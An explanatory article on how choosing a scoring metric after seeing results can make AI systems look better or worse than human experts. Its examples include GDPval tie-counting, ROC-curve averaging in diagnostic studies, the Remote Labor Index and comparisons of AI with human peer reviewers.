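# Choosing the metric after the results in claims that AI beats or trails human experts

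## What a comparison between AI and experts consists of

Researchers often compare an artificial intelligence (AI) system with people who do the same work for a living, such as doctors, mathematicians, forecasters, or reviewers of scientific papers. They give both sides the same tasks, score the results, and report who did better. These studies usually produce more than one score, and the result can depend on the metric, which is the rule that turns answers or work into a number. For example, an AI system may make fewer mistakes than a doctor overall but overlook more of the patients in danger. Some research teams decide which metric to emphasize only after they have seen how both sides did on several. This is called post hoc metric choice, and it can make AI look better or worse than experts.

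### The decisions behind one sentence

"AI outperforms experts" is shorthand. It means that one AI system, with a certain allowance of computing and attempts, did better than certain people working under certain conditions on a certain set of tasks, given one way of scoring each task, one way of combining the scores and one rule for what counts as winning. Somebody has to choose each of these. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe a test of office work that they built at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and are unusually open about how they made these choices.

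GDPval's tasks come from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who turned real pieces of their work into 1,320 assignments across 44 occupations. Each assignment takes a professional seven hours on average. All of them are done at a computer, with full instructions given at the start. The benchmark leaves out physical labour and work that relies heavily on tacit knowledge or on talking to other people. Models did worse when they were given less context. A win on GDPval therefore shows that a model is better at well-specified desk work, but not that it is better at the whole job.

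An AI's score depends on the model and on how it is run. Without any change to the model, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored higher when allowed to reason for longer before answering, and a prompt telling it to rigorously check its work added another five percentage points to its win rate.

The other side of the comparison is the human baseline, which consists of the people whose score the AI has to beat and the conditions they worked under. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which one language model plays a whole panel of doctors. It correctly diagnosed 80% of a set of difficult published cases, or 85.5% when the team configured it for maximum accuracy. Generalist physicians, who could not search for information, diagnosed 20%. A later version of the work appeared in the journal *Science* in October 2026. In that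 version, the system scored about 83% and doctors who were allowed to look things up scored about 36%, according to 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, described the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians. The earlier result had made it four times as accurate, even though the AI's score was lower then. Access to reference material is the obvious explanation for the change, though the two groups of doctors may have differed in other ways.

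Some studies set a tougher human baseline. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at designing AI experiments, uses the best human attempt on each task as its expert baseline. Others do not measure human performance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), an overview of such comparisons, assigns people a score of 100% on household tasks for robots because people do these tasks routinely. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) complained that machine learning had no agreed way of measuring human performance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, now asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualified them and how the developers recruited them, which readers need to know to tell whom the AI beat.

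Someone then has to score the work. In GDPval, professionals from the relevant occupation rank unlabelled pieces of work side by side, which takes them more than an hour per comparison. The blinding is imperfect, since one of the models, Grok, occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, so a different panel would have returned a somewhat different result. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much energy AI work uses, has the same kind of task but has another AI model do the grading, and that model matched the human verdict in 23 of 32 comparisons. Besides the share of tasks on which the AI did at least as well as the expert, it reports a total that credits each success with the dollar value of the task. In that total, one high-value task can outweigh several low-value ones.

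The rule for declaring a winner gets the least attention, but it can change the score a lot. In *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model "outperforms industry professionals" on GDPval and reported a score of 70.9%. That is the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the model's work or called a tie. An appendix also gives 49.8% for clear wins and 61.0% for a version of the scoring without ties. When graders could call a tie, professionals won outright in only 29.1% of comparisons, so the model leads on all three figures and the rule changes only the size of its lead.

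Counting ties as wins makes more difference to the apparent speed of progress. The older GPT-5 scored 38.8% on wins plus ties and 35.5% on clear wins. From that model to the newer one, the headline score rose by 32 points but clear wins rose by only 14, so more than half of the improvement came from ties. Other papers can also adopt such a rule, as *Joules-to-GDP* does when it cites GDPval and defines success as wins plus ties.

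### Twenty cases and two winners

In GDPval, the choice of rule did not change which side came out ahead, but in other comparisons it can. In an invented example, an AI system and an expert each review the same 20 medical cases and raise an alarm when they think a patient is in danger. Four of the patients are. The AI judges 17 cases correctly and the expert 15. But the AI misses two of the dangerous cases and raises one false alarm, while the expert misses none and raises five false alarms.

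| Measure | AI | Expert | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (all cases judged correctly) | 17 of 20 (85%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | AI |
| Dangerous cases detected | 2 of 4 (50%) | 4 of 4 (100%) | Expert |
| Harmless cases cleared | 15 of 16 (94%) | 11 of 16 (69%) | AI |
| Alarms that proved real | 2 of 3 (67%) | 4 of 9 (44%) | AI |

The AI's lead in three of the four rows means very little, because the last two rows both count the same five false alarms against the expert. It is better to weight the mistakes by how much harm they do. If a false alarm has a weight of 1 and a miss has a weight of *c*, the AI's mistakes total 2*c* + 1 and the expert's total 5. The AI is therefore better when *c* is below 2. The two tie when *c* is exactly 2, and the expert is better when *c* is above 2.

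Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so anyone who uses it to decide the winner has set *c* to 1, probably without noticing. That might be reasonable if an alarm leads straight to risky surgery and the missed condition is mild. If a miss means an untreated heart attack and a false alarm means a second blood test, *c* is surely far above 2. The right value depends on what happens to the patients afterwards and can't be calculated from the comparison's data, so two sensible people with different clinics in mind can name different winners from the same table. A comparison like this has a metric-dependent winner, which doesn't by itself mean that anyone has done something wrong.

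Luck could also account for the gap in accuracy. One standard tool for judging that is the p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the AI and the expert were equally accurate. Suppose that the AI's one false alarm was on a patient about whom the expert also raised one. Then they differ on six cases, with the AI alone right on four and the expert alone right on two. If a coin toss had decided each of the six, a split at least as uneven as four to two, in either direction, would occur 69% of the time, so the p-value is 0.69. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05, and this result is far above that threshold.

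A confidence interval gives a range rather than a yes-or-no answer. The usual 95% interval comes from a method whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. One standard formula gives a range of about 64% to 95% for the AI's accuracy of 85% on 20 cases, and about 53% to 89% for the expert's 75%. The two ranges mostly overlap.

People often misread both tools. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean a 3% chance that the two sides are equal, and a statistically significant gap can be too small to matter. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) is a guide to such misinterpretations. Ten years later, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found them still widespread, even among people with advanced statistical training. The most important limitation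 for this report is that the ordinary calculation assumes the researchers would have tested the same measure whatever the data had looked like.

### Choosing after the results

Suppose the company that built the AI looks at the table of 20 cases and announces that its system is more accurate than experts. If the AI had caught all four dangerous cases but lost on accuracy, the company would have announced that its system never misses a patient in danger. This is post hoc metric choice, which means deciding which measure to headline after seeing the results on several. It gives the company several chances to win by luck, where a fixed measure would give it one. If the company had committed to accuracy a year earlier, the table would be the same, but the choice would not be post hoc.

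Openly reporting many measures helps readers and is different from choosing the metric after seeing the results. OpenAI's appendix is a fair example. The headline uses the most flattering of the three scores, wins plus ties, but Patwardhan and colleagues had already reported that measure two months before GPT-5.2 came out, so OpenAI did not need to see the new model's results to choose it.

A team can also choose a poor measure before seeing the results. If the team that ran the 20-case test had publicly named accuracy beforehand, in a setting where a miss can kill, it would have acted properly, but its conclusion would still be useless to a hospital.

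Choosing the metric after the results is also different from testing the wrong task. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski describes a dispute over ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's medical chatbot. According to widespread headlines, it had underestimated the severity of 52% of emergencies. The researchers had made the model choose one multiple-choice answer after a single message. A member of OpenAI's health team, who has a stake in the result, replied that about 85% of the failures came from one scenario, and that in over 80% of the worrying cases the model asked for more information when it was allowed to. A group at Macquarie University also concluded that the rate was "highly contingent on evaluation format". If these critics are right, the problem was the task the researchers set, and scoring the same multiple-choice answers differently would not have fixed it. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence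 in Machines* discusses the general problem that the way researchers administer a task can hide an ability the model has.

Choosing a metric after seeing the results differs from fabrication, which means making up data. After such a choice, every number in the paper can still be true, and anyone who repeats the calculations will get the same answers. Researchers can also make the choice in good faith, if they became convinced after seeing the results that accuracy was the sensible measure all along.

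### Signs that a choice was post hoc

The results table looks the same whether researchers chose the metric before or after seeing the results. The strongest evidence of when they chose it is a plan they registered before they had results. Medicine has the longest experience with such plans, because researchers who run clinical trials have to name a primary outcome. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, define it as the prespecified outcome that matters most to patients, clinicians and others with a stake in the trial, and they want researchers to base the number of participants on it. In a comparison between AI and experts, the primary outcome would be the one measure that decides the main question, whatever the other measures show.

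Checking a trial report against its plan is laborious but simple. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 and compared each report with its plan or registry entry. The trialists had correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and had added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without declaring them as new. Goldacre and colleagues counted a change as correct reporting if the trialists openly declared it, which seems right, since there can be good reasons for a change. Hopewell and colleagues give the example of outside evidence that the planned time point was unsuitable. They regard a change as much more problematic when the researchers have already seen which group did better. According to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion guideline for trial plans,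 discrepancies between plan and publication tend to favour statistically significant results, which is the pattern that post hoc choice would produce.

A vague plan is little evidence that the metric was chosen before the results. *Guidance for defining outcomes in clinical trials* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses a registry entry that gives only the name of a depression questionnaire and four dates. Up to 27 different results would fit that entry. A plan for an AI study that names only "accuracy" is also too vague, because it doesn't specify which cases count, how many attempts the model gets and what happens when it declines to answer.

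Where no plan exists, an earlier version of the paper may show what changed. Kucharski describes a study in *Nature Medicine* that compared general AI models with specialist medical ones. The published peer-review history shows that the researchers already had results when they added a third benchmark, and that they added it because reviewers had criticised the first two. An earlier version alone can show that a comparison changed without showing why.

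The weakest sign is an outcome that the researchers measured but left out of the abstract. Hopewell and colleagues warn against abstracts that select only the significant secondary results, and many readers read only the abstract. But an abstract can't include everything, so an omission becomes suspicious when the favoured side lost on the missing measure.

### Claims that AI falls short

The same applies to people who want the AI to lose. A professional body could take the same 20 cases and announce that AI misses half of all patients in danger. The AI did miss two of the four, but the announcement leaves out the expert's five false alarms. If the body chose detection as its metric only after seeing the table, it did the same thing as the company.

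The losing side can also reject the measure after seeing the results. OpenEvidence, the maker of a medical AI tool, had advertised a perfect score on the United States medical licensing exam. When its tool did worse than the general models in the *Nature Medicine* study, the company argued that the models had seen some of the benchmark questions before and that one scoring scheme rewarded arbitrary matters of style. Those objections may well be sound. Kucharski asks whether people would have dismissed the licensing exam as unlike real medicine if the tool had done badly on it.

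## Scoring rules and thresholds that change the winner

In the 20-case example, the expert caught every dangerous case and the AI caught only half of them. The expert may have been better at recognising danger, or may just have been more willing to raise the alarm, which would also explain the five false alarms. Someone who raised the alarm for every patient would catch every dangerous case without any skill. A fair comparison of skill has to allow for how readily each side raises the alarm, usually by using a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

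### Skill and threshold

Researchers who study diagnosis call the people who interpret scans or slides "readers". They measure each reader's sensitivity, the share of sick patients the reader flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients the reader clears. In the 20 cases, the expert had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 69%, while the AI had 50% and 94%. The false-positive rate is 100% minus the specificity, so the expert's was 31%.

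A reader can trade one number for the other. Suppose that each scan gives the reader some amount of suspicion. Among healthy patients the amounts follow a bell curve centred on 0, and among sick patients they follow an equally wide bell curve centred on 1.9, in units of one standard deviation. The reader raises the alarm whenever the suspicion exceeds a threshold *t*. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, the false-positive rate (FPR) is 1 − Φ(*t*), and the sensitivity, also known as the true-positive rate (TPR), is 1 − Φ(*t* − 1.9). Eliminating *t* from the two equations gives the ROC curve:

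TPR = Φ(1.9 + Φ⁻¹(FPR))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. A reader who lowers the threshold moves along this curve, with more detections and more false alarms, but gets no better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. A more skilful reader would have a higher curve, with a larger number in place of 1.9. The area under the curve (AUC) measures this skill as the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect discrimination and 0.91 for this curve.

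Real readers only roughly follow such a formula. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) fitted a curve of this family to radiologists' fine-scale grades of mammograms. The area under the fitted curve was 0.921, compared with 0.934 for the curve drawn directly from the grades.

An AI system that scores each case has a complete ROC curve, because researchers can try every threshold, while a doctor who answers yes or no supplies a single point. In many studies, researchers therefore need some way to decide whether the AI's curve or the doctors' scatter of points is higher.

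### Averaging the readers

The simplest way to compare a group of doctors with an AI is to average the doctors' sensitivities and specificities and check whether the resulting point falls below the AI's curve. In an invented example, two equally skilled readers both fall exactly on that curve, but Reader A flags few cases and Reader B flags many.

| | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Sensitivity on the readers' curve at that rate |
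|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 5% | 60% | 60% |
| Reader B | 40% | 95% | 95% |
| Average of A and B | 22.5% | 77.5% | 87% |
| AI model | 22.5% | 80% | 87% |

The model beats the average of the two readers, with more detections and the same number of false alarms. But it lies below the ROC curve that both readers are on. If the model's own curve has the same shape as theirs, it would catch 48% of sick patients at Reader A's false-positive rate, where Reader A catches 60%, and 91% at Reader B's rate, where Reader B catches 95%. It would therefore do worse than each reader at that reader's false-positive rate, even though it beats their average. This happens because an ROC curve bows upward, so a straight line between two points on it passes underneath, and the readers' average is the midpoint of that line. The gap between the average and the curve grows as the readers' thresholds move apart.

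The average does describe the service patients receive if a hospital sends each of them to A or B at random. As a group, they get a sensitivity of 77.5% and a false-positive rate of 22.5%, and replacing that service with the model would catch more disease without adding false alarms. The model would therefore be better than the present service, but it would still be false to claim that it reads scans better than radiologists. If both readers can shift their thresholds on request, the hospital could do better than the model by having them agree on a threshold in the middle.

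Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, point out that statisticians who pool diagnostic studies have advised against this averaging for decades. Yet a systematic review they cite found naive averages in at least 70% of publications that compared AI with people. The error consistently favours the AI, because researchers average only the human side. The practice has continued. *Artificial Intelligence to Assess Dental Findings from Panoramic Radiographs* (2025) compares an AI with the average of four readers on 118 dental X-rays. It reports that for one of the findings, dark areas around the root of a tooth, the AI's sensitivity was 68 percentage points higher and its specificity was "non-inferior", meaning no more than 5 points worse, a margin the researchers had set in advance.

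Even that strict a margin allows a large difference in sensitivity, because ROC curves are very steep at low false-positive rates. On the curve above, a reader who moves from a false-positive rate of 0.1% to 3% raises sensitivity from 12% to 51% with no gain in skill. The dental AI's 68-point lead is larger than that, so the AI may well be better at this finding, but some of the lead could come from the threshold alone.

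### What the critics propose instead

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer borrow their remedy from meta-analysis, which pools results from separate studies. They treat each reader as a small study and fit one summary ROC curve through all the readers' points. They tried this on several well-known comparisons, including a study by Esteva and colleagues of an AI that classified skin lesions. In that study, the average of 22 dermatologists fell inside the AI's curve, which made them look worse than the AI, but only four of the 22 were worse than that average point. The summary curve gave the dermatologists an area of 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 0.98), compared with 0.94 for the AI.

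The developers of CheXNet, an AI that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, compared it with four radiologists on a test set with only about 60 cases of pneumonia. They first reported average sensitivity and specificity. In a later revision, they switched the main metric to the average F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of alarms that are real, and found the AI significantly better. It is unclear whether they chose F1 after seeing the results. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer calculated an area under the ROC curve of 0.73 for the radiologists, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.83, and the AI's 0.77 is well inside that interval. The interval is wide because it allows for chance in which four radiologists took part, which the usual calculation ignores.

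These re-analyses are limited because Oakden-Rayner and Palmer estimated most of the data by eye from published charts. Averaging understates the readers' performance because the curve bends, but whether the correction is large enough to reverse a particular result depends on those estimates.

The summary curve also covers thresholds that no reader used. The area under it depends partly on how doctors would perform at a false-positive rate of 80%, a rate that nobody observed and no clinic would accept. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021), in *Human Versus Machine*, make a related criticism of studies that draw a human ROC curve by joining the best doctors' points to the two corners of the graph. Doctors cluster around the thresholds that suit their work, so such a curve is too low elsewhere.

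Asking readers to grade their suspicion on a scale would give each of them a full ROC curve. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer object that this often tests something doctors never do. For example, radiologists report a lung nodule as present or absent, but one study had them score nodules on a 100-point scale. The objection is weaker in mammography, where grading is normal practice. Researchers can also compare specificities at one fixed sensitivity, such as 90%. Merry and colleagues consider this the best existing method, but researchers still have to choose the sensitivity, and a different choice might change the winner.

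They propose a dominance table, adapted from a method for comparing AI models with one another. It lists which reader or model makes the least costly mistakes under each combination of costs and disease frequency. For the two readers and the model above, the best choice depends on one number, *k*, the cost of a miss relative to that of a false alarm, multiplied by the number of sick patients per healthy one. Reader A is best when *k* is below about 0.88, the model when it is between 0.88 and 1.17, and Reader B when it is higher. This is much more informative than "the AI beats the average reader" because it shows that a hospital should prefer the model only under a narrow range of conditions.

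Merry and colleagues make a mistake in their worked example. They imagine an eye-screening programme in which 17.7% of people have the disease and a miss counts the same as a false alarm. Model A comes out best in their table, and they suggest running it at 93% sensitivity and 60% specificity. Among 1,000 people, that means about 12 misses and 329 false alarms. Specialist C, with 75% sensitivity and 92% specificity, would have 44 misses and 66 false alarms, less than a third as many errors in total. The formula multiplies the ratio of the error weights by the number of sick people per healthy person, when it should use the number of healthy people per sick person. The method works once this is corrected, but Merry and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't account for chance. In a small study, the rankings may therefore partly reflect luck.

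The two proposals differ on whether a doctor's threshold can move. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer regard it as a matter of temperament that varies even within one person, so they compare whole curves. Merry and colleagues treat it as the product of clinical experience, and compare doctors at the thresholds they already use. In the invented example, the model is useful for some values of *k* if the readers' thresholds are fixed, and for none if either reader can move to the middle of the curve. An experiment that asked doctors to change their thresholds would help settle this, but neither paper reports one.

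### How good the work has to be

People who score tests of office work also need a threshold for how good a piece of work must be to count as a success. GDPval's two scores use different thresholds. One counts wins and ties, and the other counts only clear wins. OpenAI published both scores for the same models, including GPT-5.2 Pro, a version of GPT-5.2 for harder questions.

| Model | Wins or ties | Clear wins | Professional clearly better |
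|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 35.5% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | 49.8% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 60.0% | 25.9% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, but whether GPT-5.2 Thinking "outperforms professionals" depends on how ties are counted. It falls just short if the phrase means producing better work more than half the time, and passes easily if a tie is good enough. The Pro version leads it by 10 points on clear wins but only 3 on wins or ties, so counting ties removes most of the gap between them.

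In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) prefer to count ties in the AI's favor. On some tasks the professional's work leaves little room for improvement, so a tie may be the best result possible. That is a good reason to count ties when the question is whether a client could use the AI's work, but a weaker one when the claim is that the AI is better.

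A still more lenient rule would require only that the work be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate the work on which GPT-5 had lost. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the new graders preferred GPT-5's work after all. The rest were acceptable but not as good as the professional's. Together with the first table, these figures suggest that very roughly four in five of GPT-5's pieces were usable, though the professional had beaten it in three out of five comparisons.

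*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), released in the same month as GDPval, reported a result much less favourable to AI. The study gave 240 projects, mostly jobs that freelancers had already completed for clients, to AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step work with software tools. Its main measure, the automation rate, counts a project only if the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it. Three evaluators judged each project by majority vote. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six.

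By October 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues had reported that the best models were "approaching industry experts", while Mazeika and colleagues had reported that they performed "near the floor". GPT-5 scored 38.8% on Patwardhan's test and 1.7% on Mazeika's, the Remote Labor Index. In December, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 outperformed professionals, but the model scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

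The scoring rules explain little of the gap between GPT-5's scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Both scores count ties as successes, and GPT-5 scored 35.5% on GDPval even without ties. The Remote Labor Index also requires that a client would accept the work. But that requirement alone could reduce 35.5% to 1.7% only if no reasonable client would accept about 95% of the work on which GPT-5 clearly beat professionals, which is hard to believe.

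Most of the difference must come from the tasks and from how the agents worked on them. GDPval asks mainly for research and writing, and the results are usually text or office documents. The Remote Labor Index has more animation, 3D modelling, music and architecture, where AI was much weaker. Evaluators found that 36% of the agents' deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. According to Brand and Burnham, the first tests also limited agents to one hour per project and had little of the relevant software installed.

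Remote Labor Index projects were also longer, averaging 29 hours of human work against 7 for GDPval, but length is probably not the main reason the results differ. Models did worse on longer tasks in GDPval, but *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a later report from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that co-developed the index, found no such decline on the Remote Labor Index. Models still failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes.

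Scores later rose, and in the same article Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, reached 15.8%. By then each agent had up to 24 hours per project, over 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised drafts, so part of the improvement came from better conditions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. That is more than 16 times the best score 13 months earlier, but the model still fell short of the freelancer on nearly three in five projects.

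The choice between partial credit and a pass mark can also make the same kind of work look nearly finished or not good enough. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on the regular work of Epoch AI's staff, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They scored the results against a list of requirements, and the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models, including newer versions of both, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. An employer who wants a first draft would care about the average score, while one who hopes to leave the job entirely to the AI would care whether the work meets the standard.

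### Two claims of human-level language ability

In January 2018, news outlets reported that computers had overtaken people at reading. The claim was based on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), in which the answer to each question is a string of words from a Wikipedia passage. Its exact-match score credits only answers identical to one a human annotator chose. On this measure, people scored 82.3%, a Microsoft system 82.7% and an Alibaba system 82.4%.

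SQuAD also has an F1 score, which works on words instead of patients and gives partial credit for overlap with the annotators' answer. People still led on F1, with 91.2% against 88.5% for Microsoft and 88.6% for Alibaba. Combining the two measures shows that when answers were not an exact match, people's earned about half of the possible F1 credit on average, and the machines' about a third. People more often had the right answer with a word too many or too few, while the machines more often picked the wrong words. F1 seems the better measure for a claim about reading ability.

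Two months later, a Microsoft team announced that its system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual raters had judged the translations one sentence at a time and found no significant difference in quality. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk then had professional translators compare the system's output with human translations, both as single sentences and as whole documents. On how well the translations kept the meaning, they preferred the machine's sentences 50% of the time and the human ones 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. With whole documents, they preferred the human translation 52% of the time and the machine's 37%. Someone who sees only one sentence can't spot mistakes such as translating the same name in two different ways. On fluency, the translators preferred the human version in both conditions, so the parity claim had depended on what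 the raters saw and what they had to judge.

### Changes of measure that keep the order

Some changes of measure can't alter the winner because they keep the final scores in the same order from best to worst. Mathematicians call these monotone rescalings. One example is converting accuracy into an error rate, where the lower rate wins. Another is the Brier Index, which restates forecasters' average squared error on a scale where higher is better. Choosing between such versions after seeing the results can still change how impressive the win looks. An improvement from 98% to 99% accuracy, for example, can be reported as a gain of one percentage point or as a halving of the error rate.

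Rescaling that preserves the order of scores always keeps the same winner if it comes after averaging, but it can change the winner if it comes before. Suppose an AI gets grades of 70 and 70 out of 100 on two tasks, and an expert gets 100 and 30. The AI has the higher average, 70 against 65. Squaring each grade keeps the order within each task, but the average of the squares is 4,900 for the AI and 5,450 for the expert, so the expert wins. The choice of pass mark can also change the winner. The AI passes both tasks and the expert passes one if the pass mark is 60, but if it is 80, the expert still passes one and the AI passes neither.

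Giving some tasks or qualities more weight, as composite scores do, can also change the order. Mazeika and colleagues ranked the same agents in several ways. Grok 4 shared second place on the automation rate but ranked behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in money earned, because the projects it completed had paid less. ChatGPT agent was fifth on the automation rate but third on Elo, a rating from head-to-head comparisons that also gives credit for partial progress. Each agent completed only two to six projects successfully, so one more success could have changed the rankings by automation rate and money earned.

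A rescaling must also apply to both sides. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators and tuned it on older models. The judge scored newer models far too high, giving 17.9% to GPT-5.5 and 18.8% to Claude Opus 4.8, where the human evaluators had given 6.3% and 8.3%. It still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Someone who only wants to know which model is best could use it, but it would nearly triple the share of projects on which GPT-5.5 appears to match a professional.

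## Combining several qualities into one verdict: AI and human peer reviewers

Before publishing a paper, a scientific journal sends it to a few researchers in the same field, who write down what is wrong with it. This process, called peer review, has no answer key. A criticism can be correct but trivial, or important but mistaken, so anyone comparing AI and human reviewers has to rate several qualities and decide how much each should count. Researchers often combine these ratings into a single number, called a composite score, and the rule for combining them can determine whether the AI or the human reviewers score higher.

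### 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. Each paper's original manuscript and human reviews were public. Three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, reviewed the same manuscripts. They could open the supplementary files, run the code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites. The human and AI reviews contained 2,960 separate criticisms, and 45 scientists who knew the papers' subfields spent 469 hours rating them.

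The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of correct criticisms as 0, 1 or 2, and for those rated at least 1, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. Kim and colleagues call a criticism "fully positive" when it is correct, scores 2 for significance and comes with enough evidence. After rating all the criticisms of a paper, each scientist also picked the best and worst human reviewers and said which AI reviews were at least as good as those reviewers' reviews.

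| Measure (average over papers) | GPT-5.2 | Top-rated human | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 86.2% | 92.3% | Human |
| Significance, from 0 to 2 | 1.61 | 1.39 | AI |
| Enough evidence | 97.1% | 92.2% | AI |
| Fully positive | 60.0% | 48.2% | AI |

Some of the AI reviewers' mistakes were misreadings. Claude Opus 4.5 faulted a paper on air quality for ignoring a known bias in climate models, although the manuscript devoted seven lines and an equation to correcting it. The AI reviewers also did work that people tend to skip. Only GPT-5.2 checked the code behind a physics paper, and it found that the manuscript didn't make clear which of two versions of the method the researchers had used.

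When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's to be at least as good as the top-rated human's 48.6% of the time and worse the other 51.4%. Kim and colleagues write that these overall judgements corroborate the composite. Both put GPT-5.2 ahead of the other two AI models, but only the composite gives it a clear lead over the best human. The interval around the 48.6% (38.7% to 58.5%) is too wide to tell which was better. The overall comparison also favoured the human somewhat, because the scientists had just chosen that reviewer for writing the best review overall.

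### Where the AI's lead comes from

On the composite, a false accusation and a correct remark about a typo both score zero. The counts that Kim and colleagues publish let us separate the two. They are counts of ratings, so some criticisms appear twice, because two scientists rated each of 27 papers. The percentages differ slightly from those above because they weight each rating equally rather than each paper.

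| Verdict on the criticism | GPT-5.2 (442 ratings) | Top-rated human (1,139 ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully positive | 259 (58.6%) | 544 (47.8%) |
| Correct but minor | 124 (28.1%) | 496 (43.5%) |
| Correct and significant, too little evidence | 1 (0.2%) | 26 (2.3%) |
| Wrong | 58 (13.1%) | 73 (6.4%) |

The human reviewers score lower on the composite mainly because they made so many minor remarks. Without those remarks, 544 of the human reviewers' remaining 643 ratings are fully positive (85%), compared with 259 of GPT-5.2's 318 (81%). This calculation is slightly unfair to both sides, since some of the wrong criticisms were probably about minor matters too.

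The AI reviewers had instructions to give at most five criticisms, only significant ones, and to back them with detailed evidence. Their prompt also included a warning that experts would check whether the criticisms were correct, so it covered nearly all the criteria on which the scientists would later score the reviewers. The human reviewers had written for journal editors, who generally want to hear about small errors too.

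Kim and colleagues describe the limit of five criticisms as a stricter bar for the AI and argue that averaging by paper removes the imbalance. Averaging by paper stops long reviews from outweighing short ones, but adding five small corrections to a human review with five strong points still lowers its score from 100% to 50%. The limit may matter less than the instruction to stick to major issues. When the team raised the limit to 15 for a newer model, GPT-5.4, the model made about seven criticisms per paper, and the share that an AI judge rated as fully positive stayed at around 95%.

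The human made far more useful criticisms than GPT-5.2, with 544 rated fully positive against 259, or about five per review against fewer than two and a half. An author who wants to find as many real problems as possible would be better off with the human review, but would have to read through more small points. Counting criticisms also changes the result on correctness. A larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms were wrong, but it made so few that it had fewer wrong ones in total, 58 against 73.

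### Weights inside a composite

Like accuracy in the 20-case example, every composite implies weights, even if nobody has written them down. The next table shows four rules for combining the same ratings, each of which puts the top-rated human in a different place.

| Rule | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Top-rated human | Human's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share fully positive | 58.6 | 54.7 | 51.3 | 47.8 | Fourth |
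| Average of correctness, significance and evidence, each out of 100 | 88.1 | 86.9 | 84.6 | 85.2 | Third |
| Fully positive minus wrong, per 100 criticisms | 45.5 | 39.4 | 33.9 | 41.4 | Second |
| Fully positive minus twice the wrong ones, per 100 criticisms | 32.4 | 24.0 | 16.5 | 34.9 | First |

Some of the gaps are small enough to be luck, such as the 0.6 points between the human and Gemini on the average. But the human's rise from last place to first comes from how each rule treats minor remarks and mistakes. An all-or-nothing rule penalizes minor remarks, the human's weakness, as heavily as mistakes. An average gives partial credit for them, because a trivial but correct criticism still adds to the correctness score. Subtracting wrong criticisms penalizes the AI models, whose weakness is making mistakes.

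The human reviewer overtakes GPT-5.2 when the penalty for one wrong criticism cancels out more than about 1.6 fully positive ones. The break-even penalty is about 0.8 for Claude and about 0.3 for Gemini. The right penalty depends on who reads the review. Authors know their paper and can usually dismiss a mistaken criticism quickly, so a penalty below 1.6 seems reasonable for them. An editor without time to check might reject a sound paper because of one confident mistake, and would want a higher penalty.

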